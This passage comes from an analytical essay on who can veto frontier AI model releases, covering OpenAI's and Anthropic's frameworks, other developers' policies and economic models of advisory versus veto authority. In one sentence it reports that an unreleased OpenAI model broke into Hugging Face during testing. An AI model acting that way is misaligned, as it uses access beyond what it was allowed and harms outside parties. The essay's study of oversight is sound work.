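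Appendix B gives the power of reversal to the full board. OpenAI had described the committee's role more strongly in September 2024, when it made the SSC an independent oversight committee chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter. It said management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. In October 2025, OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds allowed it.

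The SSC can veto a launch, but a launch does not need its approval, so it goes ahead if the directors have not had time to form an objection. Outside directors also depend on employees to tell them what is wrong. Appendix B lets the SSC ask for reports, but it does not require anyone to tell the committee before a launch that leadership has rejected the SAG's advice. OpenAI could fix this by requiring leadership to send the SSC every unfavourable recommendation at least five working days before release.

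Management's choice to hold a model back is also a decision, so under Appendix B the board could in principle reverse it and order the launch.

### OpenAI's second framework and the unfinished rewrite

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements such as California's frontier AI act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

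The new framework adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of dangers, and it counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also contains a firm-sounding rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless the company adds sufficient safeguards.

It adds much less about who decides. A model whose risk is acceptable "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, but the text doesn't specify who approves it. OpenAI must document why it considers the risk acceptable, taking the SAG's recommendations into account. OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for more detail about deployment decisions.

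The procedure now includes the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union. The board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, but the document does not explain whether it could stop a European release that the chief executive in San Francisco had approved. A parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, so it would be unwise to count the board's oversight as a veto without seeing the subsidiary's own rules.

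Material changes to the new framework go to both the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. The head of preparedness is among those who may propose changes. By August, Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness, had moved to work on self-improving AI, according to The Next Web. A reader therefore needs to check whether the people named in a procedure still hold their posts.

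OpenAI then announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework itself, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026. OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

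OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December 2026, so Appendix B is still the best available guide to the company's decision rights. When a new version appears, the passages to check first are the filibuster clause and the one on what the SSC must be told before a launch.

The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. OpenAI did add many safeguards in the meantime, but a safety team could not have used the 2025 sentence to insist on new rules first, because it stated an expectation rather than a promise. *Path to Astra* also does not name who made that judgment, so the third question has an answer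 in the rules but no public answer for this model.

OpenAI has other points at which work can stop. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within its instructions and limits. These come before broad use inside the company. The card also describes monitoring that alerts staff who can halt a running task. A blocking test can be as strong as a required signature or only a formality, depending on who sets the pass mark and who can waive it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives guidelines on whether to continue training a model, which is a separate decision from releasing it.

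### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. It was the fifth version in less than five months, so anyone relying on it should check for a later one.

The procedure centres on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's released models and some used only internally. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for release or further development that depend on it. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the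 internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body.

The RSO is also responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions. This looks like required agreement on the scale of staff powers, because a launch would need two approvals, including the RSO's.

The policy does not say what happens if the RSO refuses to approve a launch that the chief executive wants. If both must approve, the launch waits until one of them gives way or the board, as the chief executive's superior, settles the matter. If the RSO is an employee like any other, the chief executive can overrule the refusal. The first reading fits the text better, since the policy lists approval among the RSO's own duties. The policy also makes the RSO responsible for judgment calls about how to interpret it, so the RSO could even claim the right to settle the question, though a chief executive would probably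 not accept that just before a launch. The policy could remove the doubt with one more sentence stating that a refusal by either person stops the release until the board decides.

The RSO's power does not belong to the safety team. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, whose main job was in research. The policy does not specify who appoints or can dismiss the RSO. The experts who assess a model's risks have something closer to compulsory consultation, because the chief executive and the RSO must receive their Risk Report but need not agree with it.

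Even that consultation is not tied to each release, because a model can come out between two Risk Reports. If the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not state that this analysis has to go through the same approval steps. The main written check on a model released between reports is therefore the RSO's duty to approve deployment decisions, which applies only to "relevant" decisions.

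Earlier versions of the policy made it easier for the RSO to justify refusing a release, because they committed Anthropic not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise that Anthropic will follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It does promise that Anthropic will delay development and release as needed when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe. In other cases an RSO who wanted to refuse would have to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, which is easier to dispute than a missing safeguard.

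Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to hold back a model when no rule requires it. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced such a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people without a financial interest in the company some control over it. The Trust had five trustees when Anthropic described it in 2023, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They were to elect a growing share of the board, reaching a majority within four years. A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

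Trustees who dislike how the company makes release decisions can elect different directors, who can then replace the chief executive. This takes too long to be much help in stopping a release that is only days away.

The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Trust a more direct power in one situation. A company may argue that its model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same risk, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats this as an extra commitment for special cases.

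Anthropic needs the Trust's agreement here. It cannot properly go ahead if the trustees do nothing, whereas a release at OpenAI proceeds if the SSC does nothing.

The policy's weak point is that it does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role, and therefore whether the Trust must give its approval. The chief executive and the RSO approve the report, so they could present the case for release as resting mainly on other arguments, and then they would only have to inform the Trust. Trustees who read the report could object, but only after the decision had been made. It would be safer to let the Trust decide whether its approval is necessary.

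OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The rule does not require the board's approval. In the same situation, Anthropic must get two more bodies to agree and describe in the Risk Report how the comparison with competitors affected its assessment. OpenAI's rule is better than Anthropic's at alerting the public but worse at stopping the release.

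The Trust gained further rights in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, the choice of reviewers requires its approval, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of giving them the report but does not have to wait for the comments before going ahead. The trustees can also address the public, and Anthropic (2026) included closing commentary from them in its annual Public Benefit Report.

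All these rights depend on a policy that the board can change without the Trust's consent, as long as it consults the Trust first. Directors elected by the trustees may hesitate to remove the Trust's powers, but that restraint comes from how Anthropic chooses its board, not from the policy.

Anthropic has more detailed rules than OpenAI for what happens if someone skips a step. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The board receives a quarterly summary of all reports. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but it doesn't have to tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

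At least 200 employees also receive the full Risk Report, so many informed people inside the company could notice a misleading account of a model's dangers. Anthropic must publish its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks, but it has no explicit duty to tell the public that the chief executive went ahead over the RSO's objection.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that accountability was a common element, meaning that the companies intended to set up internal and external oversight, but this does not settle who can stop a release. The documents that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI issued in 2025 are a starting point, but companies revise these rules often, so each answer is worth checking against the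 current edition.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 allows the company to make a model that has reached a "critical capability level" generally available only after an appropriate governance body judges the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The framework gives three examples of governance bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

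This is required agreement, which is formally a stronger check than the SAG's advice at OpenAI. Its strength in practice depends on who sits on the council and how it votes. If research and product executives have a majority, the council could approve a model over the objections of every safety specialist on it.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, sends the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or to their delegates, who make the final decision. Because governance is these officers' job, they should find it easier to refuse a release than the head of a product division would. The staff who write the recommendation still have only compulsory consultation. The next questions are whether a more senior executive can overrule the officers and whether a delegate could come from the team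 that wants the launch.

Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, the research or product teams review the risk that remains after safeguards, with reviewers from other disciplines if necessary. They advise a leadership team, which decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. "Leadership team" could mean several different groups of people, so an employee trying to stop a release would need to know who is on it.

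xAI's risk framework of August 2025 provides for "risk owners", people responsible for reducing particular risks. This resembles Schuett's advice to make individual executives responsible. But responsibility for a risk is not the same as authority over a release. A risk owner for biological weapons who can improve the filters, but cannot hold the model until they work, has a job that belongs mostly to the line.

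### The written powers compared

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its safety team a veto in writing. At OpenAI, the chief executive and directors have the power to stop a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive has it, the RSO probably does, and the board and the Trust do in one situation. In the table, "not stated" means the company's published policy does not answer the question, and "confirm" marks a point to check in the current edition or with the company.

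| Developer and date of rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Who may overrule the decision | Duty to disclose an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | SAG | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; the SSC can also delay or halt a release | Not stated; employees may request the SAG's recommendation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Staff experts, through the Risk Report | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Not stated, including when the chief executive and the RSO disagree | No public duty stated; the board and the Trust receive the decision and internal feedback |
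| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | A governance council | Confirm | Confirm |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Confirm | Confirm |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research or product teams and other reviewers | A leadership team | Confirm | Confirm |
| xAI, August 2025 | Confirm; risk owners work on particular risks | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm |

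## Estimating whether a refusal would hold

Written rules are a poor guide to what happens when a refusal becomes expensive. A chief executive may stop a release because they believe a warning from a safety team with no veto, or may override a team that has one. Economists have modelled both situations, mostly to study company boards and trading floors. Their models help identify which facts to find out, though they can't predict what a particular chief executive will do.

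### How advice can decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models when someone without the right to make a decision effectively makes it. A superior and a subordinate must choose one project, or none, from at least three that look alike at first. For each person, at least one of the projects would be disastrous. Both investigate, and each learns either everything about the projects or nothing. The subordinate then makes a recommendation, and the superior chooses.

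At an AI developer, the superior could be the chief executive, the subordinate the head of safety, and the projects different ways to release a model: to everyone on Thursday, to a short list of customers, or to everyone after a month's work on the filters. A chief executive who has learned what each plan would lead to picks the best one for the company, whatever the head of safety recommends. A chief executive who has learned nothing should accept the recommendation, because a blind choice could be disastrous and the recommended plan is probably worth something to the company. In that case, the head of safety has real authority despite lacking formal authority.

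When the superior keeps the formal right to decide, the expected payoffs are:

uₚ = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − gₚ(E)

uₐ = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − gₐ(e)

- uₚ is the superior's payoff and uₐ the subordinate's (Aghion and Tirole call them principal and agent).
- B is the profit the superior gets from the superior's favourite project, and b is the private benefit the subordinate gets from the subordinate's favourite.
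- E is the probability that the superior's investigation succeeds, and e is the same for the subordinate.
- α is the share of B that the superior can expect if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. β is the share of b that the subordinate can expect if the superior's favourite goes ahead. Both lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean that the two want similar things.
- gₚ(E) and gₐ(e) are the costs of investigating, which rise more and more steeply with effort.

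With invented values of E = 0.2, e = 0.7 and α = 0.6, the chief executive decides from personal knowledge 20% of the time. The head of safety's recommendation determines the outcome 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). In the other 24% of cases, neither knows anything and they do nothing.

Aghion and Tirole assume that a project stops if no one knows enough to judge it. This assumption is where their model fits AI developers worst. A developer that has already announced a launch date may well launch without that knowledge, unless its rules require a signature first.

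If the superior hands over the formal right, the payoffs become:

uₚ = e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B − gₚ(E)

uₐ = e·b + (1 − e)·E·β·b − gₐ(e)

An informed head of safety now always prevails, and the chief executive's knowledge matters only when the head of safety has found nothing. Because nobody can overrule the result, further effort by the head of safety is now worth (1 − βE)·b, up from (1 − E)·b, while the chief executive has less reason to investigate. So the company gets more thorough testing but gives up some control over what it releases.

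Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that give subordinates more real authority while the superior keeps the formal right. One is overload, since a chief executive with forty other decisions will accept more recommendations unread. But two others can work against a safety team. Under time pressure, a superior tends to approve whatever has been proposed, which at a developer is usually the product team's launch plan. A superior who wants to keep subordinates motivated may also build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters, so a chief executive who has followed the safety team's advice on ten minor releases could still reject it on the flagship model.

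Some evidence suggests that subordinates can restrain a chief executive. Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013), in *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*, counted executives as independent if they had joined the company before its current chief executive took over. Companies with a smaller share of such executives were less profitable and did worse for their shareholders after large acquisitions, even allowing for the independence of the board. Bad chief executives may drive out the old team, which would make the lack of independent executives a symptom of bad leadership. It would be surprising if that explained the whole result, but the study cannot rule it out.

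### When an independent checker fails

The economists Landier, Sraer and Thesmar argued in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* that companies can benefit from internal disagreement, because a boss who depends on the willing work of people with different preferences has to pay more attention to the evidence when choosing a project. In *Financial Risk Management* (2009), they then asked when this sort of check breaks down, using a model in which a trader picks one of two assets and a risk manager approves or refuses the purchase.

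A public signal indicates which asset will pay off. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, and so leans towards the riskier asset even when the signal favours the safer one. The risk manager also considers how much of the bank's capital the purchase would tie up. When the signal favours the safer asset, the trader follows it only if:

θ·F(θ·h(R₂))·g(R₂) > (1 − θ)·F((1 − θ)·h(R₁))·g(R₁)

Here θ is the probability that the signal is right. R₁ and R₂ are what the riskier and the safer asset pay if they succeed, and g and h are the trader's and the risk manager's rewards for that payoff. F(x) is the probability that the cost of capital is below x, and so the chance of approval. The left side is the trader's expected reward from following the signal, and the right side is the expected reward from gambling.

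To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose the signal is right 75% of the time, the risk manager gets a reward of 1 for any asset that succeeds, and the cost of capital is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The risk manager then approves the safer asset 75% of the time and the riskier one 25% of the time. The trader follows the signal unless the bonus for the riskier asset is more than nine times the bonus for the safer one. Without a risk manager, a bonus three times as large would be enough to make the trader ignore the signal.

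The protection weakens quickly. If the risk manager earns half as much for the safer asset's success as for the riskier one's, the limit drops from 9 to 4.5. If the reward is flat but the signal is right only 60% of the time, the limit is 2.25. Safety tests on a new model can easily be that unreliable, so a developer might gain more from better tests than from giving the head of safety a more senior title.

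Landier and colleagues also let the trader offer the risk manager something in return for approval, such as a well-paid job on the trading floor. This can defeat a check that would otherwise have worked, and it becomes more likely as the gap between the trader's and risk manager's rewards grows. The researchers' remedy for a weak check is to charge more for capital when the trader goes against the signal, and in their model a large enough charge always works. Before 2008, the Swiss bank UBS instead passed its cheap funding on to its trading businesses without adjusting for their risks. For a developer, the nearest equivalent to the charge is a rule that a failed test automatically adds, say, two weeks of outside testing. The rule would still do little good if the tests gave the company little information.

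### A worked example with invented numbers

An imaginary developer wants to launch a model. The safety team refuses and asks for a month to repair the filters, which would cost the company $200 million in sales. The chief executive thinks that launching now carries a 2% chance of serious harm, and that such harm would cost the company $3 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected loss from launching now is 2% of $3 billion, or $60 million.

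Overriding the refusal therefore gains the company $140 million, and the refusal holds only if the override itself would cost more than that. In general, a refusal holds if:

K > D − p·L

K is the loss the chief executive expects from an override, D is the cost of the delay, p is how much the delay would reduce the chance of harm, and L is the company's loss if the harm occurs. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate can act without asking, and the superior can reverse the decision but loses something by doing so, and therefore reverses it only when enough money is at stake.

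Now suppose the safety team's evidence raises the chief executive's estimate from 2% to 8%. The expected loss becomes $240 million, which is more than the delay costs, so advice alone is enough. The two costs are equal at a risk of about 6.7%.

Both calculations assume that a month's work would remove the whole risk. If the work would only halve the risk, the delay is worth half as much, and a chief executive who considers only the company's money would no longer agree to it, even at an estimate of 8%. A safety team should therefore bring evidence both that the model is dangerous and that the repair will work.

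| Case (all figures in $ millions) | Cost of delay | Expected loss avoided | Gain from overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% risk | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 8% risk | 200 | 240 | −40 (advice is enough) |
| 2% risk, delay only halves it | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| 8% risk, delay only halves it | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 2% risk, rival about to launch | 500 | 60 | 440 |
| 8% risk, rival about to launch | 500 | 240 | 260 |

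A team without a veto loses some influence with every false alarm, because the chief executive's response to a warning depends on the team's record. If a team objects to 85% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, its objection should raise the chief executive's estimate that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 8%. If the team objected to half of all harmless models, the same objection would raise the estimate to only 3.4%, and the launch would go ahead.

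**Harm to outsiders.** If serious harm would cost the world $20 billion, including the company's $3 billion, then launching now at a 2% risk has an expected cost to the world of $400 million, twice the cost of the delay. The company still has an expected gain of $140 million from overriding the safety team. If the delay costs the world the same as it costs the company (a rough assumption, since customers lose something by waiting and rivals pick up some of the sales), it is worthwhile for the world at any risk above 1%, but for the company only above 6.7%. A veto is most useful between those two figures, because a profit-minded chief executive would reject the safety team's advice there even while agreeing with the team about every fact.

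A $1 million fine for overriding the team reduces the company's gain from $140 million to $139 million, so the company still has reason to override it. To make the refusal hold, the fine would have to exceed $140 million, or $280 million if the company had a 50% chance of avoiding it.

**Resignations.** If the chief executive expects ten senior researchers to resign over an override, and puts the cost of each departure at $20 million, the override costs $200 million and the refusal holds. If the chief executive expects only five to resign, it costs $100 million and the launch goes ahead. Researchers can't resign over an override they never hear about, so a rule that employees must be told of every override could do more to deter overrides than the fine.

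If a competitor plans to launch a similar model next week, the month's delay might cost $500 million instead of $200 million. Ten resignations would no longer be enough, and neither would a risk estimate of 8%. The safety team would have to show a risk of almost 17%, even though its evidence had not changed. A veto that would hold for one release could therefore fail for the next, so it is worth repeating the estimate before each major release.

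The chief executive's own estimates are the least reliable numbers here. Someone who badly wants to launch can find reasons to lower a risk estimate from 2% to 1%, especially if a bonus depends on the launch. K also depends partly on the personal consequences for the chief executive, who may hesitate to sign an override and defend it to the board even if doing so wouldn't hurt the company.

### A team that pays nothing for delay

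Salespeople complain that a safety team with a veto will refuse too much, because it is blamed for disasters but not for lost sales. Even a fair-minded team would cause some extra delay. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares companies in which a project needs two approvals with companies in which either of two people can approve it. If each person independently approves a project with probability p, it passes with probability p² under the first rule and p(2 − p) under the second. Requiring both approvals blocks more bad projects but also more good ones.

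Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of harmless models and 30% of dangerous ones.

| Rule | Harmless models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 30% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 9% |
| Either may approve | 99% | 51% |

The bottom row shows the risk of having deputies. If one executive refuses a launch and the product head can take it to another, the developer releases more than half of the dangerous models.

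Whether the second signature is worthwhile depends on whether we count only the company's losses or the world's. Out of 100 models, two of them dangerous, it delays about nine more than a single reviewer would. At $200 million each, that costs roughly $1.8 billion. It also stops 0.42 more dangerous models on average, which saves the company about $1.3 billion and the world about $8.4 billion. With these numbers, the complaint is right that the second signature is a net loss for the company, but the world as a whole still benefits. The benefit would be smaller if both reviewers relied on the same test report, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

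*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) gives the complaint more theoretical support. It finds that a principal who keeps a veto over a better-informed agent typically does worse than one who delegates fully, unless their interests conflict to an extreme degree. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (Marino, 2007) replies that a veto can beat delegation at any level of conflict if it makes the agent drop poor proposals and such proposals are common enough. Dessein's result is a decent argument against giving a safety team a veto over minor design choices. It has much less force for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the launch team gets the revenue while people outside the company bear most of the harm. A safety team that runs its own tests also may not be less informed than the launch team.

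A narrowly drafted veto can address much of the remaining complaint. The rules could require the team to give written reasons tied to a named danger, and its refusal could lapse after 30 days unless it produced new evidence.

### The person who gets the veto

Giving a post a veto changes who gets appointed to it. A chief executive who would hire a stubborn, brilliant sceptic as an adviser may want someone more agreeable if the person in the post can stop a launch. The fair comparison is therefore between a sceptic without a veto and a milder person with one. If the sceptic spots 80% of dangerous models and the chief executive listens half the time, the sceptic stops 40% of them. A milder person who spots 30% and always gets their way stops 30%.

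This seems to me the best of the objections. The obvious reply is to have the board's independent directors choose the veto holder and to let only them dismiss that person. The chief executive would then have less chance to pick someone unlikely to use the veto. This only partly answers the objection, because directors usually ask the chief executive's opinion of candidates.

A veto may also change how hard its holder works, though theorists disagree about the direction. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people investigate more when nobody can overrule them. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) found that an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker works harder to find evidence. Giving that adviser the decision can discourage this effort, because someone with the final word can rely on a hunch instead of having to persuade anybody. However, an adviser who disagrees also tends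 to disclose evidence selectively.

When the chief executive can override a safety veto, the head of safety knows that the team's work will probably count, but still needs good evidence in case the chief executive considers an override. A veto without an override would remove the pressure to have good evidence, which is one reason not to regret that such a veto is so hard to create.

### Information that the line keeps back

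Product engineers may speak less freely to a safety team that can block a release than to one that only advises. *Accept or Reject*, a study of approval decisions, describes how a biased proposer can mix cases that should be refused with enough good ones that the approver does best to accept them all. The more biased the proposer, the more bad projects get through. In that model, an approver with no information of their own does no better than if the proposer had made the decision. A safety team that knows only what the product team tells it could therefore have a veto that makes no difference.

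The safety team can guard against withheld information by testing the model itself, with direct access to the model and to the first test results. Aghion and Tirole also point out that an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces checkable evidence that rules out the disastrous option. A safety team can do the same if a release requires its signature, because the product team then loses time by withholding a test result.

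A reviewer whom the engineers like may still be better. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) summarises a model of company boards in which aggressive directors gather more information for themselves and friendly ones communicate better with the chief executive. In that model, shareholders do best with a somewhat friendly board if the chief executive is well informed and a somewhat hostile one if not. By the same reasoning, a friendly reviewer is preferable when the engineers already know what is wrong with an AI model. But engineers often don't know what a new AI model can do until someone tests it, which favours an aggressive reviewer.

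A veto may also make the safety team more candid. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose preferences differ sharply from the superior's withholds some information, for fear that a better-informed superior will overrule them. A head of safety with a veto can't be overruled, so they could admit to the chief executive that a test result is shaky, whereas an adviser might be tempted to leave that out.

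### A veto that nobody has used

A safety team that has never refused a release may have a very strong veto. In Landier and colleagues' model, when the check works, the trader stops proposing the wrong asset because the risk manager would probably reject it. Similarly, a product head who expects a refusal has the filters repaired in advance, and the head of safety approves the release without objecting. But a head of safety who expects to be overridden, or fears for their job, also approves without objecting, so a lack of refusals alone doesn't show whether the veto is strong.

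A safety team that has never been overridden may have real authority, or it may have given up objecting. Aghion and Tirole warn that people censor themselves when they know a proposal will fail. What happened before the team signed off is better evidence than the number of overrides. If early versions failed tests and the product team then moved the launch date or rebuilt the filters, someone was taking the safety team seriously. If versions failed and nothing changed, the signature was probably a formality. If no version ever failed, the models may have been harmless or the tests too easy, and the veto remains untested.

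How much a past refusal shows depends on the money at stake. If a team has held up a $5 million launch, that shows only that the chief executive would rather give up a few million dollars than override the team, and a few million is far less than $140 million.

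## Checking the safety team's independence, time and resources

When a safety team has never refused an expensive launch, its working conditions are the best remaining evidence of whether a refusal would hold. An employee can learn most of what matters about those conditions in a week or two, but outsiders have to infer it from job advertisements, leaked memos and resignation letters.

| What to check | Sign of failure | What to ask for |
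|---|---|---|
| Appointment, pay and dismissal | An executive who builds or sells models can replace the head of safety or set their bonus | The names of everyone between the head of safety and the board, and of whoever approves the head's pay |
| Testing time | Management announces the launch before the team has the final model | The dates on which the team received the final version, finished its tests and saw the launch |
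| Computing power | The team must ask research for chips each time it wants to run a test | The team's quota, its actual use last quarter and who can cut it |
| Access to the board | Warnings reach directors only through the executive they criticise | The last occasion on which safety staff met directors without management in the room |
| Freedom to object | People who objected have left or changed jobs, and colleagues are afraid to discuss why | The present jobs of the last few people who opposed a launch |

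### Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the head of safety

A head of safety whose bonus and next job depend on the head of research has an incentive to find a model acceptable. The best protection is for independent directors to appoint this person, set their pay and approve any dismissal. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no such rule, and Anthropic's policy does not specify who appoints its Responsible Scaling Officer.

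Job advertisements are one source of evidence. In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks, at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The duties included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. The advertisement can't override OpenAI's framework, which gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, even though these duties sound like functional authority.

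The equity deserves as much attention as the duties. Suppose the holder has shares worth $4 million and a successful launch raises the company's value by 5%. The launch makes the holder $200,000 richer, more than a third of a year's salary. The risk managers in Berg's mortgage study had a fixed salary, so approving a loan earned them nothing. Shares also lose value after a disaster, which gives their owner some reason for caution. But the gain from a launch comes soon and fairly reliably, while the loss comes only if something goes wrong and the company has to pay for it. A developer that can't hire good people without equity could at least make the head of safety wait several years before selling it.

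Turnover in OpenAI's top preparedness post has been high. The company reassigned Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, in mid-2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng then oversaw the work until Weng left the company and Quiñonero Candela changed roles. The newsletter Obsolete quoted him as saying that he missed hands-on work and had become an intern on a healthcare team. He later took charge of recruiting. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran preparedness after them, had also moved to other work by August 2026.

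There is no public evidence that OpenAI moved any of them for opposing a release, and Quiñonero Candela's account of his own move sounds ordinary. But a head of preparedness who expects to move to another department of the same company after about a year is in much the same position as the staff officers Dalton studied. It is also hard to build a record of sound warnings in a year.

### Safety teams under the head of research

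Mia Glaese took charge of both research and safety in OpenAI's July 2026 merger. She was already a vice-president of research and the head of alignment (the work of making models behave as their developers intend). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relayed *Wired*'s account of the staff memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke and reporting to Glaese.

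Glaese in turn reports to Mark Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the change. There are therefore at least two research executives between the head of safety and the chief executive. If a tester finds that a new model can plan an attack on a water company, either executive could decide that the finding needs more work before it goes any higher. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) offers another route, though leadership chooses its members. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the SAG in 2025, also left the company in July 2026.

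Mark Chen explained the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them closer together, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Early involvement is a real advantage, because a safety researcher who is there at the start can have the most dangerous virology papers removed from the training data. That may take a few days and make a later refusal unnecessary. It also helps that Glaese came from alignment.

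Critics usually object that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Combining the two can also leave gaps in the record. When separate executives run research and safety, a dispute over a launch produces emails, meetings and eventually a decision by someone senior to both. An executive responsible for both can settle the same dispute alone, and a director who later asks who overruled the safety team may find no official record that anyone did.

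The merger probably helps OpenAI train safer models but makes it harder for the safety team to reject one. The company could keep most of the benefit by splitting the work. Researchers who train models to behave well and engineers who build filters could stay under Glaese, since their work is part of the product. The people who run the final tests and write the recommendation could report to someone outside research, with a right to go to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

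Heidecke left after the reorganisation, but that doesn't establish that he left because of it. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and the company's second-in-command among those who left at around the same time, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Safety staff left in unusual numbers, including the head of ethics after less than a year, but so did commercial staff.

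OpenAI has also reorganised its safety teams so often that no one arrangement should be assumed permanent. According to The Next Web, the July merger was the second in under two years to put safety under a research lead. The company had closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage resigned. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company disbanded another team in early 2026, after 16 months, and moved its seven employees to other teams. A charter gives a safety team little protection if an executive can dissolve the team by memo, so the charter should require the board's consent to dissolve it.

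### Time to test the model that will ship

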